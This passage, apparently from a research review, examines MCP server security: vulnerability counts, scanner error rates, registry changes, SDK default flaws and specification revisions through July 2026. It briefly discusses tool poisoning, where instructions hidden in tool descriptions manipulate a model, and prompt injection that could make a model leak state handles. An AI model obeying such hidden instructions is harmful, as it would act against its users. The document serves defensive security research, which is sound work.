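A second group of seven records, dated January 2026, is more reliable. At least six of them also have a default date, but the search ended in February 2026, so those dates can be wrong by at most about two months. Seven disclosures in two months, after 17 in all of 2025, suggest that the pace was rising, although the numbers are small.

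He and colleagues write that their filter kept all known high-severity cases from public advisories. However, the 24 records don't include the flaws in MCP Inspector (CVE-2025-49596), mcp-remote (CVE-2025-6514) or Anthropic's filesystem server (CVE-2025-53109 and CVE-2025-53110). The researchers knew of the first two, because they cite reports about both. They had two people recheck 30 of the rejected records, but this could not reveal records that the search had missed.

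Adding these four flaws would barely change the percentages. At least three of them are Critical or High, and at least three are command injection or path traversal:

Critical or High: (21 + 3) ÷ 28 ≈ 86%

Injection, code execution or path traversal: (16 + 3) ÷ 28 ≈ 68%

The dataset is therefore a reasonable guide to the kinds of flaw that get a CVE, but a poor guide to how many there are. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes a similar search of the US National Vulnerability Database, made in the same month, that returned 116 records. The researchers matched 35 of them to open-source MCP servers, more than three times the 11 that He and colleagues found. They then read the security advisories and issues of 100 GitHub projects, which brought the total to 53 flaws in 45 servers. A CVE search alone would have missed about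 a third of these flaws.

He and colleagues also maintain an online version of their dataset, with records beyond the original 24. They look for additions by periodically reviewing databases and advisories, so the dataset will always lag somewhat behind new disclosures. It also draws on CVE records, which leave out most prompt injection attacks on hosted services.

### Scanning source code

Scanning code can reveal flaws that nobody has reported, but it also produces many false alarms. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, describe how they used AI agents to examine about 19,000 repositories of MCP servers for the security company Trend Micro. An agent running on Google's Gemini flagged 17,558 possible flaws, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers picked 2,287 at random and gave them to an agent running on Claude, which kept 438. They then checked those 438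 by hand and confirmed 93:

93 ÷ 2,287 ≈ 4.1%

The most common type was SQL injection (26%), in which an attacker's input changes the meaning of a database query. Remote code execution followed at 22.5%, then path traversal at 19%.

To estimate how many repositories have an exploitable flaw, Oliveira and Fiser multiply 4.1% by 19,000 and get about 770. This is a mistake, because 4.1% is the share of flagged flaws that were real, not the share of repositories that had one. The percentage should apply to the 15,000 flagged flaws:

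15,000 × 4.1% ≈ 610 flaws

The 93 confirmed flaws were in 68 repositories. At the same ratio, 610 flaws would be in about 450 repositories, or 2.3% of the total. The true number of affected repositories could be lower, because a full check would probably find more flaws in each one. It could also be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 candidates that the Claude agent rejected.

Oliveira and Fiser also found signs of AI-written code in 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed flaws, compared with an estimate of at least 20% overall. This is weak evidence that AI-written code is less secure, because the signs they looked for, such as emoji and many error-handling blocks, are more likely to appear in large projects, which also have more room for flaws.

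*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher success rate. The researchers' program made 27,123 reports about 10,121 servers, whose code they collected between April and July 2025. They tested 150 of the reports in a sandbox and confirmed 124, or 83%.

Part of the gap between 4% and 83% comes from different definitions of a flaw. Zha and colleagues assume the person calling the tools may be an attacker, and confirm a report if the predicted effect occurs. Oliveira and Fiser rejected 56% of the findings they checked by hand as irrelevant in context. In some of these, an attacker could change a database through SQL injection, but the server already let its users make such changes. Oliveira and Fiser's stricter definition suits a local server that only its owner uses, while the broader one suits a server open to strangers or an agent that reads text from strangers.

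Nearly a third of the reports by Zha and colleagues describe tools that are dangerous only in combination. For example, a server may block a command that deletes files but offer a tool for writing files. An attacker can write the blocked command into a script and have the server run it. The researchers confirmed 19 of the 20 such reports they tested. Their program examines one server at a time, so it would have missed Cyata's attack, which used two.

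The usual baseline for these scans is a 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues, which found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers. According to Wallarm, a security software company, about 5.5% had tool poisoning, meaning instructions hidden in a tool's description to manipulate the model.

### How the denominator changes the rate

Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, ran MCP servers instead of only reading their code. Their program starts from a tool's description, which may say, for instance, that the tool opens files only inside a certain workspace. It then sends the tool hostile inputs and checks whether the tool's behavior matches the description. Four servers affected the researchers' own machine during the tests. One deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions it had not opened.

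The program produced 508 candidate flaws. The researchers removed 103 false alarms and 152 duplicates, which left 253 verified flaws in 118 servers. The share of servers with a flaw depends on which total goes under the 118:

| Denominator | Number | Share with a verified flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the catalogue they started from | 13,875 | 0.9% |
| Selected projects that offer at least one tool | 1,404 | 8.4% |
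| Servers on which at least one tool call ran | 417 | 28.3% |
| Servers on which at least one tool call succeeded | 273 | 43.2% |

The 0.9% figure means little because the catalogue includes duplicates (it lists Anthropic's reference repository 35 times) and projects that the researchers never tested. The 8.4% figure counts more than a thousand untested servers as having no flaws, so it is a minimum for that group.

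Ananto and colleagues reasonably use 273 servers as their denominator, but this excludes other servers, many of which needed an account or another service to work, or crashed when they started. The 43% therefore describes open-source servers that researchers could run with little setup. Servers that need a login may be better or worse.

The rate also depends on what counts as a flaw. Of the 253, 115 were reflected output, in which a tool repeats hostile text without making it harmless. Another 58 were log injection, in which an attacker can forge entries in the server's log. Both are usually less serious than the 64 path traversal flaws or the three command injection flaws. Command injection makes up about 1% of this collection but 29% of He and colleagues' CVE records, which would make sense if people mostly request CVEs for serious flaws.

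Ananto and colleagues also tried five other analysis tools on the same 273 servers. Cisco's scanner flagged 46 of them, the code-analysis program CodeQL flagged 95, and a review by the model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119. Between them, the six methods flagged 206 servers. The share of servers flagged therefore depends on the tools used, and was 17% with Cisco's scanner alone and 75% with all six methods combined. Many of these alerts are unconfirmed, and some concern faulty behaviour with no security effect.

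### How many servers are online

The number of MCP servers is uncertain. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces for *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. Fewer than half were valid projects, and the rest included abandoned prototypes, placeholders and copies.

Censys, which counts servers it can reach over the internet, found 12,520 MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. It had started looking for MCP only on 24 April, so much of the rise probably came from its scanners finding servers that were already there, and the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

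One owner can also run many services. The 12,520 services were on 8,758 IP addresses, and one address had 177 of them. A family of 319 services shared the same tools and the name "Civic Agent Network", each with a different local name. Another 1,141 services offered no tools, data or prompts. Some services were probably not real systems. Censys thinks a server named "prod-corp-mcp-server", which appeared on 18 machines with what looked like API keys, was most likely a honeypot or a test.

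Censys classified 687 services as offering control of the underlying system, and about 90 had a tool with a name such as `run_command`. Censys read the tool lists but didn't call any tools, so it can't say how many would have run a stranger's command.

Padilla did call tools in his tests of the 414 servers, which came from 640 that he had confirmed as live over four scans. His program flagged many more possible flaws than the 68 he reported, including command injection on 38 servers and SSRF on 29, but he describes those counts as estimates. He verified the 68 by hand, but other people could check only the 19 that were already public.

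The evidence for one of the SSRF flaws Padilla published is a slow response. When he had the server fetch the internal address where Amazon's cloud machines get their credentials, the response took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for another address. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but it doesn't show that credentials were available there. The developer fixed the tool by limiting it to approved sites.

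Padilla found that 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Some of these used an API key or a fixed token instead, so the share open to anyone was smaller. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let a caller use their tools without any credential. That is the better estimate of open servers, but it is also uncertain. Padilla writes elsewhere that he tested only servers that required no authentication, which is hard to reconcile with the 106 and would raise the share without OAuth. An open server may also be harmless if it provides only public information.

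Padilla also reports 687 tools that could run system commands without a login. Censys gave the same number for services with system control, although the two counted different things in different groups of servers. Padilla doesn't explain the match, so the figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Three days after the 21 July scan, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared, but only nine of the 41 he had rated critical were gone. A list of vulnerable servers goes out of date within days, though the most dangerous servers seem to stay online longer. Some of the missing servers may only have been temporarily offline.

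### A census of the official registry

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covers all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry as of August 2026. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and searched it for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness.

Kraishan then measured how often his own scanner was wrong, which makes this census more useful than most scans. He read 42 alerts for each type of weakness that the scanner had found. For command injection, only seven of the 42 were real, so he reduced the rate accordingly:

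Flagged: 152 ÷ 14,353 ≈ 1.06%

Corrected: 1.06% × 7 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.18%

The same correction lowers the share of servers with any high-severity weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Most of the affected servers accept network connections without authentication, often because the developer kept an unsafe default. The corrected share is close to the 7.2% that Hasan and colleagues reported, but the two studies looked for different weaknesses, so neither result confirms the other. Kraishan warns against comparing scans whose errors haven't been measured.

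Scans differ widely in how much tool poisoning they find. Kraishan found none in 14,353 servers, Hasan and colleagues reportedly found it in 5.5% of theirs, and Padilla's program flagged 47 of 414 (11%). Kraishan's patterns would catch only openly worded instructions. Padilla may not have confirmed every alarm he counted.

A scan that finds no flaws is weak evidence that none exist. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 120 malicious servers to test two existing scanners, and one of them, mcp-scan, detected only four. The servers used twelve kinds of attack, so this result doesn't measure how often Kraishan's scanner would miss poisoned descriptions in particular.

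Users can't rely on popularity to avoid flawed servers. Kraishan found no correlation between a project's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses in its code. When he compared projects of similar size and age, the popular ones were somewhat safer, but a user choosing a tool rarely has that comparison available.

### Servers that change without notice

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one:

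| What changed between versions | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Description, packages or web address | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | About 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Web address, to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

He calls a change silent if a server's description or destination changes while its name and other identifiers stay the same. The 40.6% figure is a poor measure of danger because description changes account for most of it, and they count even if the developer only made the description clearer.

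The 370 servers that moved to a different host matter more, because the requests of users who had already connected to them could go to another machine without the protocol notifying those users. Kraishan expects that most were routine moves between hosting companies, but neither the registry nor the user's application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The registry doesn't record servers' tool definitions, so the census can't detect changes to what those tools do. The line that made postmark-mcp copy its users' email would not have counted as a silent change, because it altered the code but left the tool looking the same. The 40.6% figure therefore omits some of the most harmful changes, and it also includes many harmless edits.

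Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published. Kraishan suggests that applications record a server's host and a fingerprint of its package, and alert the user if either changes.

Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity weakness. Kraishan's explanation is that careless developers tend to produce both. The comparison doesn't adjust for project size, which could also explain part of the link, because larger projects have more weaknesses and may change more often.

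### What the classification schemes leave out

The studies also classify flaws differently. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) has the broadest scheme, with 38 categories in five groups: manipulated tool descriptions, prompt injection, identity and supply chain, access control, and data theft or overuse of resources.

| Scheme | What it classifies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, nine types | Software flaws with a CVE | Malicious packages, and failures without a CVE |
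| Padilla, ten classes | Weaknesses in servers on the internet | Flaws in local servers and in hosts such as Cursor |
| Kraishan, eight classes | Weaknesses visible in a server's code | Path traversal, and flaws in hosts |
| Shen and colleagues, 38 categories | Threats to any part of an MCP system | Whether real attackers have used them |

Kraishan's scheme has no class for path traversal. This is a serious gap, since path traversal accounts for about a fifth of He and colleagues' records and a quarter of the flaws that Ananto and colleagues verified. His 7.6% figure would probably be higher if he had looked for path traversal.

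Shen and colleagues can classify cases that the narrower schemes miss, such as Asana's exposure of customer data, which has no CVE but fits their category for failures to keep customers separate. But their grouping can hide the difference between unintentional flaws and malicious software. For example, they put SSRF in the same group as fake servers.

They kept a category only if someone had carried out the attack, either in a laboratory demonstration or in a real incident. One of their two "real-world incidents" involves malicious content in public GitHub repositories and seems to be the attack that Invariant Labs staged on its own test account. A count based on these categories would give that demonstration the same weight as a real attack such as postmark-mcp.

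Readers also need to check which scheme a report uses, because different schemes have nearly identical labels. "MCP01" means tool poisoning in Padilla's scheme, while "MCP-01" means identity spoofing in the scheme by Shen and colleagues.

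## How the MCP specification and official SDKs changed

Many developers build MCP servers with the same few official SDKs, so the maintainers can prevent a flaw in thousands of servers by changing one of them. The specification reaches further, because it also applies to people who write their own code. The maintainers have revised it four times since its launch in November 2024. These are the main changes to security:

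| Revision | Newly required | Newly offered or advised |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Rules for servers that choose to use authorization | Authorization itself, and labels for read-only and destructive tools |
| 18 June 2025 | Clients name the server for which they request a token | A page of security guidance |
| 25 November 2025 | Servers answer requests from disallowed websites with an error | More ways for a client to find the right sign-in service |
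| 28 July 2026 | Clients check who issued a sign-in response, if it says, and don't reuse credentials with another sign-in service | Sign-in services name themselves in their responses |

A proposal or release note that gives the reason for a change is better evidence of its cause than the dates are. A change made after a flaw was disclosed may have had another cause, such as requests from developers, and one made before the disclosure may still have been a response to a private report from researchers.

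### Authorization and tokens

The March 2025 revision of the MCP specification added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It gave developers of remote servers a common way to check who was calling, but using it was optional. More than a year later, about nine in ten of the public servers that Padilla tested did not use OAuth. The same revision let servers label a tool as read-only or destructive. The server writes these labels itself, so a malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only.

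The June 2025 revision requires an assistant to name the server for which it requests a token, so that a malicious server can't use the token elsewhere. Suppose Ana's assistant connects to her company's document server and to a stranger's weather server, which lists the company's sign-in service as its own. Without the rule, Ana signs in, her assistant sends the resulting token to the weather server, and the stranger uses it to open the company's documents. With the rule, the sign-in service records in the token that it was issued for the weather server, and the document server rejects it.

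Clients must name the server and servers must check the token, but this protection works only if the sign-in service supports it, according to Model Context Protocol. MCP's maintainers don't control those services, but they added the client's part to the TypeScript SDK, according to its release notes, *Implementation for Spec revision 2025-06-18*.

According to the June Model Context Protocol (MCP) changelog, the rule is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. This purpose describes a threat rather than an incident, and the internet standard behind the rule dates from 2020, more than four years before MCP, so the maintainers were probably applying a known precaution.

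### Guidance that matches earlier flaws

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance now covers hosts that install local servers with one click. A host must show the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. It should also warn about suspicious commands. Cursor's single-line box, which hid the end of long commands, would fail the first requirement.

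The security requirements for installing local servers have the clearest documented link to disclosed flaws. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed them on 22 July 2025 to address "critical security vulnerabilities" in clients that supported one-click installation. Until then, the specification had no explicit requirements for installation.

Other parts of the guidance closely match particular flaws. The guidance requires clients to accept only web addresses for sign-in pages and not to open them through a command shell. mcp-remote did not check that the address was a web address, and on Windows it opened the address through PowerShell. Another part describes a local proxy that starts servers on request, and explains how a script that steals the proxy's token could make it run any program. MCP Inspector has such a proxy. These flaws probably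 prompted the advice, but the guidance does not name them or cite any CVE.

The guidance also says that stdio "is not inherently vulnerable", which is the position Anthropic took in its dispute with OX Security.

The MCP specification's advice on server-side request forgery (SSRF) covers only the addresses that clients and sign-in services fetch during authorization. The SSRF flaws at Google and JPMorgan were in tools that fetched addresses for a caller, so a developer who followed this advice could still have introduced these flaws.

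### Unsafe defaults in five SDKs

The specification requires HTTP servers to check which website a request came from, as a defence against DNS rebinding. Several official SDKs left that check out or left it off:

| SDK | Record | Problem | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | CVE-2025-66414 | Protection off by default | 1.24.0 |
| Python | CVE-2025-66416 | Protection off by default | 1.23.0 |
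| Go | CVE-2026-34742 | Unsafe default | 1.4.0 |
| Java | GHSA-8jxr-pr72-r468 | No check of the website | 1.0.0 |
| Ruby | CVE-2026-63118 | No check of the website or the host name | 0.23.0 |

The TypeScript SDK already included DNS rebinding protection, but it was off unless developers enabled it with the `enableDnsRebindingProtection` option. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), version 1.24.0 turns it on by default for servers that are created with the SDK's helper function and run on localhost. Developers who set up the web server themselves with the Express framework still have to add the check.

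The Python fix has a similar limit. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025), version 1.23.0 protects servers built with FastMCP, the SDK's simpler interface, if they run on localhost. Developers who use the lower-level components have to configure the protection themselves.

GitLab gives both flaws a score of 8.1, while NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail* lists 7.6 for the TypeScript flaw under the newer version of the scoring system. The attack requires a server that runs on localhost over HTTP without authentication, a setup that MCP's guidance already advised against, so these scores don't mean that most servers were exposed.

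The Java SDK is the clearest case of an official library breaking the project's own rules. Mondoo reproduces an advisory that calls the missing check a "violation of the MCP specification". OSV and Rapid7 describe the Go and Ruby flaws. Five SDKs were affected, so the written requirement evidently wasn't enough to get even official developers to include the check.

In 2026 the maintainers adopted a policy that a proposed standard can't become final until the project's conformance suite includes a matching test, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They use the same suite to score official SDKs, so an SDK that ignored a new rule should fail a test. The policy doesn't by itself provide tests for older rules.

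Google handled such a flaw differently in its MCP Toolbox for Databases. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624* reports that version 0.25.0 let administrators list the permitted host names. Unless they do, the toolbox still accepts every host and website, and it prints a warning when it starts. Google avoided breaking existing installations, but anyone who upgrades and ignores the warning remains exposed.

The November 2025 revision had tightened the specification on the same subject by requiring servers to answer a request from a disallowed website with error 403 ("forbidden"), according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025). The TypeScript and Python advisories followed a week later, on 2 December. The maintainers were preparing the SDK fixes privately, so they may have been working on them and the revision at the same time, but the changelog doesn't connect the two.

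### The slow pattern match

CVE-2026-0621, published in January 2026, let an attacker stall a server built with the TypeScript SDK by sending it one request. An MCP server can offer documents through an address pattern, such as one that accepts a list of document numbers separated by commas. The SDK turned that pattern into a regular expression, a compact rule for matching text:

`([^/]+(?:,[^/]+)*)`

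This accepts an item made of any characters except a slash, followed by any number of further items that each start with a comma. But a comma is itself a character other than a slash, so the program can read every comma either as a separator or as part of an item. Each extra comma doubles the number of readings:

10 commas: 2^10 = 1,024 readings

30 commas: 2^30 ≈ 1.07 billion readings

If the address fits the pattern, the program stops at the first reading that works. If it almost fits but fails at the end, the program may try them all. GitLab's *CVE-2026-0621* (2026) warns that this can use all of a processor's capacity and stop the server from answering anyone. Miggo shows the correction, which bars commas from the items themselves:

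`([^/,]+(?:,[^/,]+)*)`

Every comma in the list is now a separator, so the list can be read only one way. The maintainers released the fix in version 1.25.2.

The flaw affects only servers that use this kind of pattern and accept requests from untrusted clients, and it gives the attacker no data. GitLab scores it 7.5, and VulnCheck's *MCP TypeScript SDK UriTemplate Exploded Array Pattern ReDoS* scores it 8.7 under the newer scoring system.

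The flaw was probably public well before the advisory. GitLab links to issue 965 on the SDK's GitHub page, and the DNS rebinding fix was pull request 1205. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, so the issue was opened before that fix in early December. An attacker would then have had at least a month to read it before a fixed version existed.

### How an SDK fix reaches users

After the SDK's maintainers publish a fix, each server's author has to rebuild the server with the new version and publish a release, and then each user or hosting company has to install that release. Some users get the fix sooner, because the package manager npm can install a newer compatible SDK when it installs a server. Copies already on users' machines keep the old SDK until they are updated.

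An SDK fix can take an extra step to reach developers who use the SDK through another package. In February 2026 the maintainers fixed CVE-2026-25536, the TypeScript SDK flaw that could send one client's response to another. GCVE's *Mcp Typescript Sdk* dates the record to 4 February. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), published eight weeks later on 1 April, covers mcp-handler, a package that relies on that SDK. mcp-handler's own code had no flaw, but versions before 1.1.0 still accepted the vulnerable SDK. A developer who kept mcp-handler up to date but never checked the SDK version could have remained vulnerable for those eight weeks.

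The four main SDKs together receive close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but the post does not include the number of servers running a corrected version.

### The stateless core of July 2026

Under earlier revisions, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could then issue a session ID for the client to send with every later request. A company that ran one server on several machines had to send each client back to the same machine or share session records among the machines. In the new version, every request carries the information the server needs, so any machine can answer it. Vaswani (2026) points out in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that session IDs were already optional, so some servers worked without them.

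Removing sessions also eliminates session IDs, which an attacker may be able to use to impersonate someone. GitLab's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) describes such a flaw in the Python SDK, which accepted a request with a valid session ID even if the access token belonged to somebody else. Version 1.27.2 fixed it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-60667 · Pypi · Mcp* (2026) confirms that servers running without sessions were unaffected.

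The redesign seems to have been made for reasons other than this flaw, with better security as a side effect. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed dropping sessions on 11 March 2026, before GitLab published the advisory on 16 July. The proposal's stated reason is that applications never had a shared definition of a session. According to the release post, developers also wanted better reliability and easier scaling.

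A server without sessions can still mix up its users. GCVE notes that CVE-2026-25536, the leak between clients, was most common in stateless deployments.

The stated aim of the new sign-in rules was to improve security. A client may use many sign-in services, and an attacker who controls one of them can try to trick the client into handing over a code issued by another. To prevent this mix-up attack, a sign-in service can name itself in its response, and the client can check that the name matches the service it expected.

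The release post says this "closes" the hole, but the project's own security guidance acknowledges that the check gives no protection when an honest sign-in service leaves its name out of the response. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to check the name if they receive one, but only advises sign-in services to send it. The maintainers expect a future version to require clients to reject responses without the name.

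The July revision also made one older recommendation compulsory. A server may now ask the user for something only while it is handling a request from the client, so it can't interrupt with an unexpected prompt. Another new rule forbids software from automatically fetching outside references in a tool's schema, the formal description of its inputs and outputs. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* includes a Python SDK flaw caused by such fetching. A malicious server could put an address in a schema and make the client open it from inside the client's own network, or read a local file. The release candidate gives no reason for the rule, so it's unclear whether the flaw prompted it.

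### Akamai's criticism

*The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, contains the most detailed criticism of the July revision. They work for Akamai, which sells protection for web applications. SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026) dates their research to 25 June, a month before the final version. The researchers welcome the end of protocol sessions and unexpected prompts, but argue that developers now have to build protections that the protocol used to provide.

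Their main example is stored state. A shopping server without sessions still has to keep track of what is in each customer's basket. It can create a basket number, called a handle, and have the model send it back with each later call. If the numbers are sequential and the server doesn't check who is calling, one customer can guess another's number and change that person's order. Zavodchik and colleagues object that the specification warns developers to verify such state but doesn't specify how.

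The maintainers' guidance partly addresses this problem. Servers that use authorization must verify every request, and no server may treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. The maintainers also suggest storing each handle under the user's verified ID, so that Ben's request for Ana's basket would fail. However, they only recommend this step and the use of random handles.

Zavodchik and colleagues are right that the work has moved to individual developers. Sessions had the same weakness, as the Python SDK flaw showed, but the maintainers could fix it once for every server that upgraded. They can't do that when each developer writes separate code for baskets, workflows or browser windows. Handles also pass through the model's context, which session IDs did not, so prompt injection might cause a model to reveal one. The maintainers see that visibility as an advantage because the model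 can pass a handle from one tool to another.

The other objections vary in strength:

- **Metadata.** A client can attach unsigned information to a request, such as a claim to be an administrator. A server that believed it would be badly insecure, but the same is true of any claim in any web request.
- **Conflicting headers.** Requests now name the tool in a header as well as in the body, so that a company's gateway can check it quickly. An attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body. Zavodchik and colleagues don't mention that servers must reject such mismatches, a rule in the release candidate they reviewed. It should stop the attack on any server that follows it.
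- **Secrets in headers.** Developers can copy a tool's arguments into headers. If they copy a password by mistake, every gateway and log along the route may record it. This is a real new risk, and avoiding it depends on the developer.
- **Interactive panels.** Servers can now supply forms and dashboards for the host to display. Hosts must isolate them, which protects the rest of the application, but a hostile panel can still ask the user for a password.
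- **Long-running tasks.** An attacker could start many expensive jobs and disconnect. Tasks are an optional extension and the server decides when to create one, so a developer can limit them. They had also existed in experimental form since November 2025.

Zavodchik and colleagues also say the July revision improved security by replacing weak sign-in methods with OAuth 2.1. MCP had based its authorization framework on OAuth 2.1 since March 2025, so most of that improvement came before the July revision.

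SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* says that the protocol itself is not becoming more vulnerable, but that the servers people build on it have more places to go wrong. Callahan's *MCP Stateless Spec Drops Jul 28* cites six weaknesses identified by Backslash Security and objects that the revision deprecates file-system boundaries. These boundaries are Roots, a feature that lets a client tell a server which folders to use. Roots relied on each server to respect those limits, and Anthropic's filesystem server failed to enforce its own. Roots will also keep working for at least a year. Removing it therefore takes away less protection than the word "boundaries" suggests.

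The maintainers do not seem to have replied publicly to Akamai. Their release post presents the sign-in changes as hardening and doesn't discuss the risks of handles.

### What the specification left unchanged

The July revision still lets a server operate without authorization. It only recommends asking the user before each tool call and running local servers in a sandbox. A stdio client still starts whatever program its configuration names. The July changelog lists no requirement to sign tools or to ask users again when a tool's description changes. No revision has given the model a reliable way to tell a tool's text from the user's instructions.

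*Compatibility at a Cost*, published in March 2026, argues that such optional clauses are a source of weakness. The paper examined SDKs in several languages and concluded that MCP had made many rules optional to suit different agents, which led to SDKs that developers could easily misuse. It lists silent prompt injection and denial of service among the possible attacks. The July revision of the specification turned a few recommendations into requirements but left the most important ones for local tools optional.

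Requiring login would burden servers that publish only public information, and requiring a prompt before every call would make long unattended tasks impossible. The maintainers could instead require protection only for tools that run commands or change data, but they would first need a reliable way to identify those tools. The labels introduced in March 2025 aren't reliable because each server labels its own tools.
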